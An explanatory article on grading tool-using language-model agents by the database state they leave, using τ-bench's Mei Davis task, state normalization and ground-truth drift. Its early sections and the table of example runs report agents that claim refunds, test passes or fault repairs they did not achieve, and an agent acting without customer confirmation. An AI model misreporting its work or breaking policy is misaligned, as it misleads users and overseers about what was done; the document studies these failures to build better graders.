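# Grading tool-using language-model agents by the database state they leave behind

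## What an agent's final database state can show

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by making tool calls, often while talking to a user. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format and ordinary software carries out, such as looking up an order or cancelling a booking. Businesses use these agents for customer service, scheduling and record-keeping, where much of the work is changing a database. One way to grade such an agent is to compare the contents of the database after the agent stops with what they should be, without grading the conversation.

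In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article Salesforce published on its engineering site in August 2026, Banerjee gives a simple example of why graders should check the database. Two customer-service agents both tell a customer, "Your refund has been processed." One has issued the refund, but the other never called the refund tool, and the invoice is still open in the billing system. To do the job properly, an agent has to find the right customer and invoice, call the right tool with the right arguments so that the invoice changes, and only then report back. The customer sees only the report, so anyone who grades just the conversations will pass both agents. Banerjee adds that a single agent can produce both outcomes with identical code and prompts, because the model decides during each run whether to call the tool.

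A read call retrieves data without changing the database, while a write call adds, deletes or alters rows. Refunding an invoice takes at least one write call, usually after a few read calls to find the invoice. The database state is everything the database contains at a given moment, and a snapshot is a saved copy of it. Every run of a task starts from the same snapshot, called the initial state. The executed final state is the state that the agent's own calls have produced by the end of the run. The state diff is the set of row-by-row differences between the initial state and the executed final state. It contains an invoice with a changed status for the agent that issued the refund, and is empty for the other agent.

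The trace is the ordered record of the agent's calls, their results and its messages. A grader is the program, second language model or person that turns these records into a verdict. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) uses "transcript" for the trace and "outcome" for the final state. In its example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but only a reservation in the SQL database counts as the outcome.

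### What the message, the trace and the state can each establish

The final message shows what the agent told the user. If a customer only wanted to know what a return would cost, that message is the whole service. But it is weak evidence of what the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted the unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports and found that 235 of them, or 69.3 percent, overstated how far the task had succeeded. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, put 679 cases (10.3 percent) in a category where the agent misrepresented the actions it had performed. Both figures are shares of a collection of failures, so neither measures how often agents misreport. The wording of a report also gives little help in telling whether it is false. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents'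 claims with their session logs and found "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had only read and searched files and had never started a test runner, though the paper's interpretation is that the agent may well have believed the claim.

A grader with the trace would catch that case, and would also catch the missing refund because the trace would contain no refund call. It would also catch what *HINTBench* (2026) calls a state false report, where a tool returns a failure or an unfinished result and the agent reports success, for instance by telling the user that it has submitted an order that is still a draft. The trace is less reliable when the call is there and the tool's reply looks fine, because the reply can be an incomplete account of the database. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes partial successes, in which a new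 row exists but some of its contents are missing or wrong, and delayed visibility, in which a write has gone through but does not yet appear when the database is read. Delayed visibility also affects a state check if the grader reads the database too early.

In an experiment from *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark about repairing faults in software systems, an outside process beyond the agent's reach restored a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent wrongly reported the fault as resolved, each time just after a test write had succeeded inside the one-second gap. The outcome checks, which examined the system itself, failed all 11. On the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. In the other six modified runs, the agent correctly reported that the fault remained, but the database state alone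 could not distinguish those runs from the 11 with false reports.

*DUET* (2026), which develops grader agents together with the agents they grade, arrived at much the same way of dividing the evidence. A grading prompt that it learned for customer-service tasks treats the trace as proof of what the agent observed, said and attempted, and direct inspection of the environment as proof of what changed.

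The executed final state shows which rows exist and what values they have when the run ends. It contains nothing about the conversation and little about the steps the agent took. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *τ-bench* has agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, point out that an agent might issue a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. This breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database the same as if the agent had asked first. They therefore describe a passing score as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for success. Banerjee makes the same point about an agent that reaches the right result after using a forbidden tool.

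The final state shows even less when a task needs no write call. If a customer asks only about a baggage allowance, the correct final state is the initial state, so an agent that does nothing also reaches it. Such tasks can affect published comparisons. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) re-examined τ-bench airline runs in which the original evaluation had graded only 51 percent of one agent design's attempts, against 98 percent of a rival's. Grading the missing attempts closed the gap between the two designs, and most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, scores the interaction, the calls and the database separately. On its read-only tasks, the database score checks only that the agent has left the initial state unchanged.

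### Observed state and target state

A database's final state is evidence of success only when someone compares it with a target state, meaning the contents, or the conditions on the contents, that count as success. People call both the final state and the target "ground truth", which obscures the difference between what happened in the run and what someone decided the task required. Anthropic's guide uses the term both ways in one table. It credits the monitoring of live systems with providing "ground truth on how agents actually perform", then faults the same method because it "lacks ground truth for grading". Both remarks are correct, because a company can log every row its agents change without having a list of the rows they should have changed.

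Let s₀ be the initial state and a₁, …, aₙ the agent's calls in order. In a test environment like τ-bench, each call acts on the database as a deterministic function T, so the same call on the same state always leads to the same next state: sᵢ = T(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). Executing the calls therefore fixes sₙ, the observed state. The verdict is C(sₙ), where C is a condition that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nothing in s₀, T or the calls determines C. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* uses a condition of this kind to define the success of a single call. For a new invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. The paper lists as a limitation that no system can infer such a condition from the call alone, so an engineer has to write one for each task.

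Software testers call the problem of telling correct behaviour from incorrect the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that makes this distinction. They list database state among the things a tester can observe, but the tester still has to judge whether that state is correct. They reserve "ground truth" for an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer, which nobody can know except in trivial cases. A real oracle D is sound if every run r that it accepts is right, D(r) ⇒ G(r), and complete if it accepts every run that is right, G(r) ⇒ D(r). An unsound database grader passes some wrong runs (false passes), and an incomplete one fails some right runs (false fails). Even a grader that reads the database perfectly can make both errors if the target state it checks against is wrong.

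One database task in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives detailed instructions to add two employees and delete one, which together imply a total of nine, but its last sentence gives the total as ten. The experimenters decided to follow the detailed instructions. After any run, a single query can show whether the database has nine employees or ten, but not which number the task's author wanted.

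A target can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Reading the database more carefully would not settle whether that should count as success. There also isn't always a single right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume a single ground-truth oracle for a software system, because engineers and users may differ over what behaviour is correct.

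Some benchmarks also produce the target state by execution. *OfficePrism*, for example, runs a list of reference calls in a fresh environment and compares the resulting database with the one the agent's calls produce. If the reference calls run without error, the tools can reach the target state, but the calls may still be wrong. If an annotator lists a refund to the wrong card, execution will produce a consistent database with the money on that card, and every agent that refunds the right card will fail.

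### Origins of the method

An early form of grading by execution comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in plain language into a database query. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017) scored each generated query on whether its text exactly matched the annotated query and on whether it returned the correct result when run, which the paper called execution accuracy. Text matching penalises a correct query for males over 18 if it tests gender before age and the annotated query tests them in the other order. The model scored 48.3 percent by text and 59.4 percent by execution on the same test questions. The paper also notes that a query that doesn't fit the question can still return the right result by chance.

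Research on task-oriented dialogue systems, which help a user find a restaurant or book a train, checked whether the user's goal was met. Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018), in *MultiWOZ*, measured whether the system had offered a suitable entity and then answered every request for details about it. The match rate in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) is closer to a state check because it measures whether the booked entities meet all the user's constraints. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) graded generated code with unit tests, which run the code and check its behaviour, because comparison with a reference solution cannot account for the many programs that do the same thing.

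*AgentBench* (2023) graded insert and update tasks by computing a hash, a short value derived from the table's contents, and comparing it with the hash of the table that the correct SQL would have produced. For tasks that only select data, it compared text answers instead.

Four benchmarks from 2024 use larger working environments. *WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compares five simulated office databases with their expected contents. τ-bench, which circulated before its conference publication, adds a simulated customer and a written policy. AppWorld, as *ProST* (2025) describes it, runs hand-written assertions on the final state of a set of everyday apps. *ToolSandbox* (2024) lists events that must happen during a run and events that must not. All four execute the agent's calls, so they obtain the observed state in much the same way, but they specify the target differently.

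## Grading one run, step by step

To grade a run by its final state, a grader works with two copies of the same database. The agent changes one copy, the grader changes the other in the way the task required, and the run passes if the two end up the same. τ-bench works this way, and its tasks are small enough to check by hand. The steps are:

1. Load the initial state into a fresh copy of the database that no other run can reach.
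2. Let the agent talk to the user and call its tools on that copy until the conversation ends.
3. Read the executed final state.
4. Load the initial state into a second fresh copy and execute the reference actions there. These are the write calls that an annotator listed as the correct solution, and the state they produce is the target state.
5. Normalize both states, which means removing differences that don't matter to the task, such as the order of the rows.
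6. Compare the two states.
7. If the user also needed information, check that the agent's messages contain it.

Step 4 is a replay, the execution of a recorded list of calls from the initial state.

### The τ-bench task format

A τ-bench domain has a database, a set of tools written as Python functions, and a policy document with the company's rules. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of its 15 tools can write to it. The airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six of its 13 tools can write to it. The agent can read the database only through its tool calls. The user simulator, a language model that plays the customer from a written instruction, sees only the conversation.

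Yao and colleagues split the state of a task into a database part, which changes deterministically, and a user part, which changes randomly because a language model writes each of the user's replies. A tool call a takes the database from s to s′ and returns an observation o to the agent: T(s, a) = (s′, o). The user may phrase a request differently in every run, and the agent may have to ask different questions, but the correct final database stays the same.

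Comparing the final database with a single target state only works if the customer wants the same thing in every run. If an instruction leaves out the payment method, the user simulator might choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and one of those runs would fail. Each τ-bench instruction therefore has to permit only one final database under the policy. Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of each instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the trace, and reworded the instruction until they found no more ambiguities. They could write the reference actions by copying and editing the agent's calls, which was easier than starting from scratch. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that the agent rarely or never solved. Even so, when they examined 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o by hand, they found four that had failed because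 of a typo or an ambiguity in the instruction, which they then fixed.

For new evaluations, Yao and colleagues recommend τ²-bench, which includes fixes to the code. The original paper's format is simpler to learn from.

### The Mei Davis task

In one retail task, a simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

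The policy forces that choice, because it allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Returning the bottle gives Mei back its price of $54.04, while the exchanges would save her $41.64. The right outcome is therefore the return, and the annotation contains one reference action, a call to the tool that returns items from a delivered order. The call has three arguments: the order number (#W2890441), the item number of the water bottle (2366567022) and the credit card on Mei's profile that should receive the refund.

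The annotation also lists two outputs, "54.04" and "41.64", which the agent has to tell Mei.

Yao and colleagues call the score the reward and define it as r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target state, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the user contain every listed output as an exact substring, and 0 otherwise. A run therefore has to satisfy both conditions to pass.

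To compute the target, the grader executes the reference action on a fresh copy, and the status of order #W2890441 becomes "return requested". It can then grade any run of the task. Here are eight possible ones:

| Run | Writes the agent made | Figures in its messages | r_action | r_output | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The return, after Mei confirmed it | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extra read calls | The return, after Mei confirmed it | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
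| Failed first attempt | The return, after an earlier call with an invalid payment ID produced an error | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claimed but not executed | None, though the agent told Mei it had made the return | Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong write | An exchange of the pet bed and the chair | Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One write too many | The return, plus a change to Mei's address | Both | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Missing figure | The return, after Mei confirmed it | Only 54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
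| No confirmation | The return, without asking Mei first | Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent can look up the order any number of times without affecting its grade, because read calls don't change the database. The agent that only claimed to make the return fails because order #W2890441 still has the status "delivered", even though it may have sent Mei exactly the same messages as the correct agent. The agent that exchanged the pet bed and the chair may have calculated both savings correctly and then chosen the smaller one. A return credited to any payment method other than the listed card would also fail, because the arguments have to match the reference action.

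The run without confirmation passes even though it breaks the policy, because neither factor of r depends on whether Mei agreed. This is why Yao and colleagues caution that r = 1 may be necessary but not sufficient.

### Two clean copies

If two runs of this task shared a database and the first agent returned the bottle, the second would find the order already marked "return requested" and could not carry out the task as intended. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, rule this out for the 507 business tasks in their benchmark, Thinkingbox. Two attempts at a task must not share database rows, side effects or anything the tools have cached, and reviewers check that every task resets to the same starting point.

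The tools' own memory matters because a call can depend on data outside the tables. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reconstructed one recorded AppWorld run in two ways and got matching rows in every table. In each copy, they then logged out of the current session and tried to add a playlist with an access token from earlier in the run. The write succeeded in one copy and failed in the other, where the earlier token and the current one were the same string, so logging out had revoked it. AppWorld keeps its list of revoked tokens outside the database. A safe reset therefore restarts the tools as well as restoring the tables.

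The grader should read the final state as soon as the run ends, before any evaluation code runs in the same process. AppWorld's evaluator can redirect the program's database classes to another database, so a later query may read the wrong one. Liu and Lu kept the original database connections open to avoid this.

### Replaying and comparing

For the Mei Davis task, a replay needs only one call to produce the target state. Writing that state out by hand would mean a file of 1,000 orders in which one has changed. The replay also reproduces any side effects of the tool, because the agent's call and the reference action run through the same code. If someone later edits the initial data or the tool, the next replay computes a new target from the edited version. But a bug in the tool affects both copies of the database in the same way, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

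τ-bench reduces each final database to a hash and compares the hashes. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, used those hashes to check 18 retail tasks that they had adapted. To each task's reference actions they added the read calls that supply the arguments, replayed the longer list on a clean database, and got τ-bench's own final-state hash all 18 times.

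Comparing hashes is fast, but a mismatch doesn't show where the databases differ. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the grader writes both databases out as text in one fixed format, computes a SHA-256 hash of each, and passes the run if the hashes match. If they don't, it returns a structured list of the differences. This list is worth including in any grader, because with hashes alone, a refund to the wrong customer and a stray space both show up only as a mismatch.

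If the agent should refuse a request, the annotator lists no write calls. The target state is then the initial state, so any change to the database fails the run. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating grading programs automatically, gives the same rule for τ²-bench.

### Normalizing the two states

Two databases can contain the same information and still differ byte for byte. A database file's layout depends on its history, and a query may return the same rows in a different order. Graders therefore usually compare the contents of the tables. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study of whether agents' actions are reversible, compares an SQLite database's schema and rows and ignores the file's layout. Liu and Lu sort the rows of each table before hashing them.

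Some values differ between two correct runs because the software generates them. The most common are timestamps that record when a row changed. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measures the damage that agents do, keeps a list of such columns for each domain and drops them before comparing. It then matches rows by primary key, the column that identifies each row, and sorts everything. To check whether this was enough, the researchers ran the same sequences of actions in five copies of the environment with different random seeds. All the primary keys and generated identifiers matched, and only the timestamps varied. Replaying one list of calls several times to see which columns change is an easy test for any new grader.

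In some environments, running the same code again can give a different result. Liu and Lu re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs. They reproduced the printed output, database changes and verdict in 42 cases with the benchmark's declared settings, and in 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before every step. In 25 of the 29 cases that did not match under the declared settings, the first mismatch was the printed expiry time of an access token, and in 24 of those the database and verdict still matched. In the other four, database rows differed, including password-reset codes and text messages. AppWorld's verdict stayed the same in all four because its assertions check particular requirements, not every stored field. An exact comparison of whole databases would have found a difference each time.

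Starting both copies from the same random seed does not fully solve this. If the agent makes one extra call that draws a random number, every later code in its copy will differ from the code in the replay. Excluding a column of random codes is usually simpler, if the task isn't about them.

Generated identifiers need more care because they can make an exact comparison fail a correct run. Suppose an agent creates booking 101 by mistake, deletes it, and creates the right booking. *Can You Undo It?* notes that SQLite's automatic numbering does not go back after an undo, so the new booking becomes number 102. The reference action creates the same booking as number 101, and the two databases don't match. The same happens if the agent makes two correct bookings in the opposite order from the annotator. The grader can avoid this by renaming identifiers consistently, so that equivalent bookings have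 the same label in both copies of the database and in every row that mentions them. This is better than deleting the number column, which would leave a payment row for booking 102 with nothing to refer to.

Every rule that ignores a difference can also hide an error. *IBLTs Measure Before They Decode* (2026), a paper on checking that two databases agree, lists relaxations that people have requested: drop the milliseconds, round to two decimal places, trim whitespace, treat a missing value as an empty string, and compare only the beginning of a long field. Each deliberately treats some unequal rows as equal. In grading agents, the danger is clearest with timestamps. A grader can safely ignore when the software created a calendar entry, but not when the meeting starts, because the user asked for that time. A rule that drops every date column would pass an agent that booked the meeting for the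 wrong day.

A grader can sometimes check a field loosely instead of comparing it exactly or ignoring it. In *EVA-Bench*, callers can prove their identity in more than one valid way, so two correct runs may leave different login records. The grader excludes the login record from the hash and separately checks that the record contains every expected entry, allowing extras.

### Failed calls and unusable runs

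The tools' code enforces some τ-bench rules. If the agent supplies a payment ID that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns "Error: payment not found". The agent can retry with the correct ID, and the final database will be the same as if it had been right the first time. Other rules appear only in the policy document. A passenger's free baggage depends on membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. If that number is wrong, the tool still makes the reservation without an error, and the reservation differs from the target.

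A failed call must leave the database unchanged so that it doesn't affect the grade. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory for agents, enforces this with transactions. It computes the result of an action separately, checks it, and then either commits the whole change or rolls it back. To verify an agent's run, *ChemWorld* replays all the actions, including those that were rejected or rolled back, and requires the outcomes to match exactly. Including failed calls is sensible in any replay of an agent's own run, because they may still have advanced a counter or used up a random number.

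Reference actions can fail too, sometimes on purpose. Hsu and Lu found calls in the τ-bench tasks that the annotators meant to fail, and kept them in the replayed sequence without requiring the agent to make them. A grader should record which reference calls are meant to fail. If any other reference call returns an error, the target state is missing a change, and the grader should stop without issuing a verdict.

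A run can also end without giving the agent a fair test. *EVA-Bench* repeats any conversation in which the simulated caller went off script. Of 714 conversations that it flagged for this, 63.9 percent had a caller who ended the call too early, for instance by giving the agent a crucial detail and hanging up in the same turn. The database would then lack the expected change, and the agent would be wrongly failed. In other runs, records are missing. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which tests how agents recover from faulty tools, has 1,944 runs, of which 17 lack a complete pair of initial and final states. It marks 65 outcomes as unknown instead of failed because of these and other infrastructure faults. When an agent simply runs out of turns, however, Li and colleagues grade the run with the same checks as any other and give no partial credit.

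### Checking what the agent told the user

τ-bench's substring check can go wrong in both directions. An agent that tells Mei she would save "about 54 dollars" by returning the bottle fails, though many customers would be satisfied with that. An agent that swaps the two figures, attaching $41.64 to the return and $54.04 to the exchange, passes if it still makes the return. The check works best for facts with one natural written form, such as a tracking number.

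Li and colleagues use a language model to judge requirements that no fixed string can express. Thirty of their 507 tasks have one or more yes-or-no criteria for the final response, such as that the agent must not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. These criteria are in addition to the database check, and a run passes only if it meets every condition, as in τ-bench.

Plain-language requirements judged by a model changed few verdicts in the one set of runs where their effect is visible. Seven of the 18 tasks that Hsu and Lu adapted have such requirements. Across 252 runs of those tasks, the judge changed ten verdicts, each time failing a run that had reached the right database.

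### The same rule in 2026

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a paper from October, states the rule in its strictest form. Its agents create a small web form for each request, collect the user's choices through it, and then make a single write call. The tasks follow the τ-bench format in ten new domains, from hotel bookings to bank accounts. For session j of task i, the score is

z(i, j) = 1 if e(i, j) = 1 and ŝ(i, j) = s*(i), and otherwise 0.

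Here e(i, j) = 1 means the agent's write call executed successfully, ŝ(i, j) is the state that call produced in a freshly reset copy of the database, and s*(i) is the state the reference action produces from the same starting state. The paper calls this measure state exact match, or state-EM. The whole database has to match, so a missing change, an extra change and a wrong value all fail. Any call that leads to the target state passes, even if it isn't the one the annotator wrote.

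State-EM has no counterpart to r_output, so an agent that returned Mei's bottle but never mentioned the $41.64 would pass. But the condition on e(i, j) always fails an agent that does nothing, whereas in τ-bench such an agent can reach the target of a task that needs no write.

A failing score does not identify what went wrong. In one case from the paper, the agent's form had a cabin-class field that the user could not edit, and the form submitted the wrong class even though the user's goal was fully specified. The state comparison correctly failed the run, but tracing the error to the form required inspecting what the user had submitted.

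## How annotated answers and tool-call sequences drift from the database

Ground-truth drift is a growing mismatch between a stored correct answer and the data or situation a grader applies it to. The term has no settled definition, and papers on agents use "drift" for several related problems. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses "state drift" for cases where an agent has the current facts in its context but acts on an older version of them. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) use "drift" for cases where a live service still accepts a recorded call but returns a different result. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) use it for cases where a benchmark no longer matches the program that generated it.

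Anyone building a grader needs to separate three causes, because they call for different remedies:

- The data change, so a stored answer goes stale.
- Someone edits the tools, the policy or the schema (the database's layout of tables and columns), so a stored target no longer follows from them.
- The agent takes a different early step from the annotator, so the reference answers for later steps describe a database that does not exist in that run.

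### When the data change

Suppose an annotator looks up a customer's open orders on Monday, correctly counts four, and stores "4" as the expected answer. One order ships on Tuesday, leaving three open. The grader then wrongly fails an agent that reads the updated database and answers "3", and wrongly passes an agent that answers "4" from a copy cached on Monday.

Freezing the initial state solves this. If every run starts from Monday's snapshot, the answer is always four. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent evaluations*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes comparing an agent's reply with an expected answer as most useful when the underlying data are static. Styles and colleagues built WorkBench on simulated databases partly because real services such as Gmail change over time.

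Replaying the reference actions on the new data does not always fix the drift. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel her most expensive open order. On Monday that is order 301, at $90, so the annotator lists `cancel_order(301)`. On Tuesday she places order 302, at $120. A grader that replays the reference action on Tuesday's data will cancel order 301 without any error, then fail every agent that correctly cancels order 302. The number 301 is a stored answer to the question of which open order costs the most, so a reference that has to work on new data needs a query that looks up the order each time.

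WorkBench computes its targets in roughly this way. Styles and colleagues wrote 69 task templates, each with a function that works out the correct changes to the databases, and generated ten tasks from each template. One task asks the agent to schedule an urgent meeting if website page views fell by more than 10 percent in the past week, and otherwise to send an email saying that traffic was stable. The function can read the page views and choose the right branch, so nobody has to record the correct action in advance.

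Live services can change enough to make most stored results unusable. Kamiński and colleagues recorded successful runs on live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to reach outside tools and data. They later repeated the calls from 246 of those runs. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33 percent gave the same result as before. Almost all the rest succeeded but returned something different. Developer tools reproduced their earlier results 90 percent of the time, while search-based scholarly and government sources did so only 19 to 25 percent of the time. Stale answers would therefore lower an agent's score more in some subjects than in others.

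To compare models fairly, Kamiński and colleagues give every agent the recorded results instead of contacting the live servers. This is more restrictive than freezing a database, because tools on a frozen database can carry out any valid call, while a recording has results only for calls that resemble those in the original run. An agent that makes different calls gets an error and fails, even if those calls would have worked on the live servers.

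Some benchmarks avoid the difficulty by choosing different tasks. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) excludes servers that keep state from one task to the next, because setting up and resetting that state would make results harder to reproduce. This and its other criteria left 33 of 369 candidate servers. Excluding servers that keep state also leaves out much of the work for which a database check is most useful, such as changing a customer's record.

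### Recomputing the answer at grading time

An agent that reports last week's audience sizes to a marketing team works with data that keep changing. For such agents, *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) replaces each expected answer with a Python function. The grader runs the function in parallel with the agent, against the same live system. A language model then splits both results into individual claims and matches them.

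Tamhane and colleagues at Adobe checked this method against three expert annotators on 53 test cases, which asked the agent to identify a modelling goal and find suitable datasets in a synthetic database. They measured the grader's agreement with the experts using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The coefficient was 0.427 with the functions and 0.331 with expected answers written in prose. Without any expected answer it was −0.379, so the grader tended to disagree with the experts. The study did not compare how well the functions and the prose answers coped with changing data.

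*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses both stored and freshly fetched answers to grade 231 tasks on real MCP servers. Of its 84 separate checking programs, four check only the format of the reply, 32 contain fixed answers for facts such as historical stock prices, and 48 fetch the correct answer when the grader runs, for facts such as current flight prices. Luo and colleagues chose this approach over a language-model judge partly because a judge's own knowledge is static and doesn't include today's prices.

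Fetching the answer late can make a correct agent fail, for example if a flight costs $412 when the agent looks it up and $398 when the grader does. Running the two lookups in parallel, as Tamhane and colleagues do, makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Scores from different days are also hard to compare, which is why Kamiński and colleagues keep live data out of their rankings. Live grading suits a company that wants to know whether its own agent works today, but comparing models requires using the same data for all of them.

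With a complete history of changes, a grader can check an answer against more than one moment. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company's software licences and records every change in a ledger. It computes the correct answer twice, once for the time of grading and once for the time when the agent's data were last fresh. In the open-orders example, an agent that answers "4" on Tuesday is giving Monday's correct answer from stale data. An answer of "5" was correct on neither day, so that error has another cause. Telling these errors apart helps in deciding what to repair. When Singh and colleagues switched off the scheduled updates to a 28-day-old cache, stale answers rose from 4 to 45 across 180 tasks, with the same model and tasks.

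The Era benchmark's data change over time in a reproducible way, so every agent works with identical data. Gruenbaum and colleagues generate a fictional company from a random seed and present it through simulated versions of products such as Salesforce and Slack. The company has three fixed states: day 0 is empty, day 1 contains the company's full history, and day 2 adds one more day of changes. The benchmark recomputes the answer key for each state, so an evaluator can ask the same question on days 1 and 2 and check whether the agent repeats the old answer. Agents can only read the company's data, so the benchmark tests what they find out, and a state diff would be empty.

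A computed answer is fair only if the agent can reach it too, so Gruenbaum and colleagues read each audited fact back through the simulated products. In one early question, their answer key linked recorded calls to customer contacts through an internal identifier. The link was correct in the underlying records, but the call system did not show users that identifier, and they could match the records only by email address. The audit rejects such questions so that correct agents are not marked wrong.

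*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' memory against answers recomputed at a series of checkpoints. Its ten scenarios contain 4,692 events. Each event has a sentence for the agent to read, and most also have a formal version for a logic program, which derives the correct answer from everything that happened up to a given date. One example asks how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 go outside her home country. In June the answer is three. In July a new record, which mentions neither Vera nor any country, cancels a hotel in Halewick and books one in Corby. Corby is in her home country, so the answer falls to two.

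Changes like this are hard to notice. The memory systems that Gao and colleagues tested updated 82.4 percent of their answers when a new record stated the changed fact directly, but only 41.1 percent when the change had to be inferred from other facts. An annotator who maintains an answer key by hand could easily miss the same changes, because nothing in the hotel booking points to the question about trips abroad. Deriving the key again from all the records updates it without anyone having to notice the change.

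### When the schema, tools or policy change

A stored target can become wrong when the policy changes, even if the data stay the same. Suppose a customer cancels a $200 booking under a policy with a 10 percent cancellation fee, so the target contains a refund of $180. If the company then raises the fee to 15 percent, the correct refund is $170. Freezing the initial database state does not prevent this error, because the change is in the policy.

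Replay helps if the cancellation tool calculates the fee, because the grader runs the same reference action through the new version of the tool and gets $170. But if the annotator wrote the amount into the call, as in `refund(amount=180)`, the replay produces $180 again. The call runs without an error, so the evaluator gets no warning. The same happens when a company changes a rule that exists only in the policy document. If it bans cancellations on the day of travel, a tool that doesn't enforce the ban will still carry out the old reference action. Someone therefore has to reread the reference actions after a policy change. Recording which policy version each task uses makes it easier to find the ones that need attention.

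Schema changes are usually simpler to handle. If the company adds a currency column to its bookings table, a stored snapshot of the old target will no longer match any agent's final state. Replaying the annotated tool calls creates a target with the new column, which can still be compared with the agent's database.

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) shows how one small edit can change several responses. The benchmark tests whether models can predict how a software service will respond after a change to its code or stored data. In one case, changing a single 0 to a 1 makes a service that limits requests reject any request of size 1. Zhang runs the same 40 calls on the old and new versions, and six responses differ. Three calls are now rejected. The other three still succeed or return a count, but with different numbers, because the earlier rejected calls no longer add to the service's counters. For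 example, a request of size 3 used to bring the count to 4 and now brings it to 3.

A stored list of the old responses would still be right for 34 of those 40 calls. Across all 255 cases in the benchmark, the old version's responses match the new version's 75.7 percent of the time, even though Zhang kept only cases where the edit changed at least one response. An evaluator who checks a few stored answers after such an edit could easily conclude that all of them are still correct. Rerunning every call on the new version finds the differences.

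Ideally, an out-of-date reference causes an error instead of a wrong verdict. The functions that Tamhane and colleagues store are ordinary code, so they fail visibly when a data service changes the format they depend on. Gruenbaum and colleagues have an automatic test that regenerates all their questions and answers from the original seeds and fails if any differ from the stored copies by even a byte, so it catches edits to the generator that change an answer. Visible failures may be rare on live services, though. In the repeated calls that Kamiński and colleagues examined, changed schemas and lost state accounted for only 0.4 percent of completed calls, while 67 percent quietly returned something different.

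### When the agent takes a different early step

The remaining cause of drift arises within a single run, even if nobody edits anything. Suppose a customer has $500 in a current account and nothing in savings. She asks the agent to pay a $120 bill and move $80 to savings. The annotator pays the bill first, and the agent makes the transfer first.

| Step | Annotator's call | Balance afterwards | Agent's call | Balance afterwards |
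|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay the $120 bill | $380 | Move $80 to savings | $420 |
| 2 | Move $80 to savings | $300 | Pay the $120 bill | $300 |

A grader that compares the calls in order finds a mismatch at both steps. A grader that checks for a balance of $380 after the first step also fails the agent, although $420 is the correct balance in this run. Both final databases show the bill as paid and the accounts holding $300 and $80. Grading the state that the agent actually produced solves the problem if the database stores only balances and the status of the bill. If it also stores a running balance for each transaction, the two histories will differ, and the grader's designer has to decide whether that difference matters.

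The annotated steps are even less useful after an early mistake. If the agent accidentally moves $90 to savings, it should move $10 back and then pay the bill. But the annotated step 2 is to move $80 to savings. An agent that followed it would end up with $170 in savings and an unpaid bill, even though its second call would match the reference exactly.

Styles and colleagues describe a real recovery of this kind in WorkBench, which gives agents 26 tools for working with calendars, email, website statistics, customer records and project tasks. The user wanted a new task on the "Front end" board. The agent wrote "Front End", got an error with the correct name, and repeated the call correctly. A grader that required the annotator's single call could fail this run because of the extra call. WorkBench passes it because all five databases match the target. Styles and colleagues call this outcome-centric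 evaluation.

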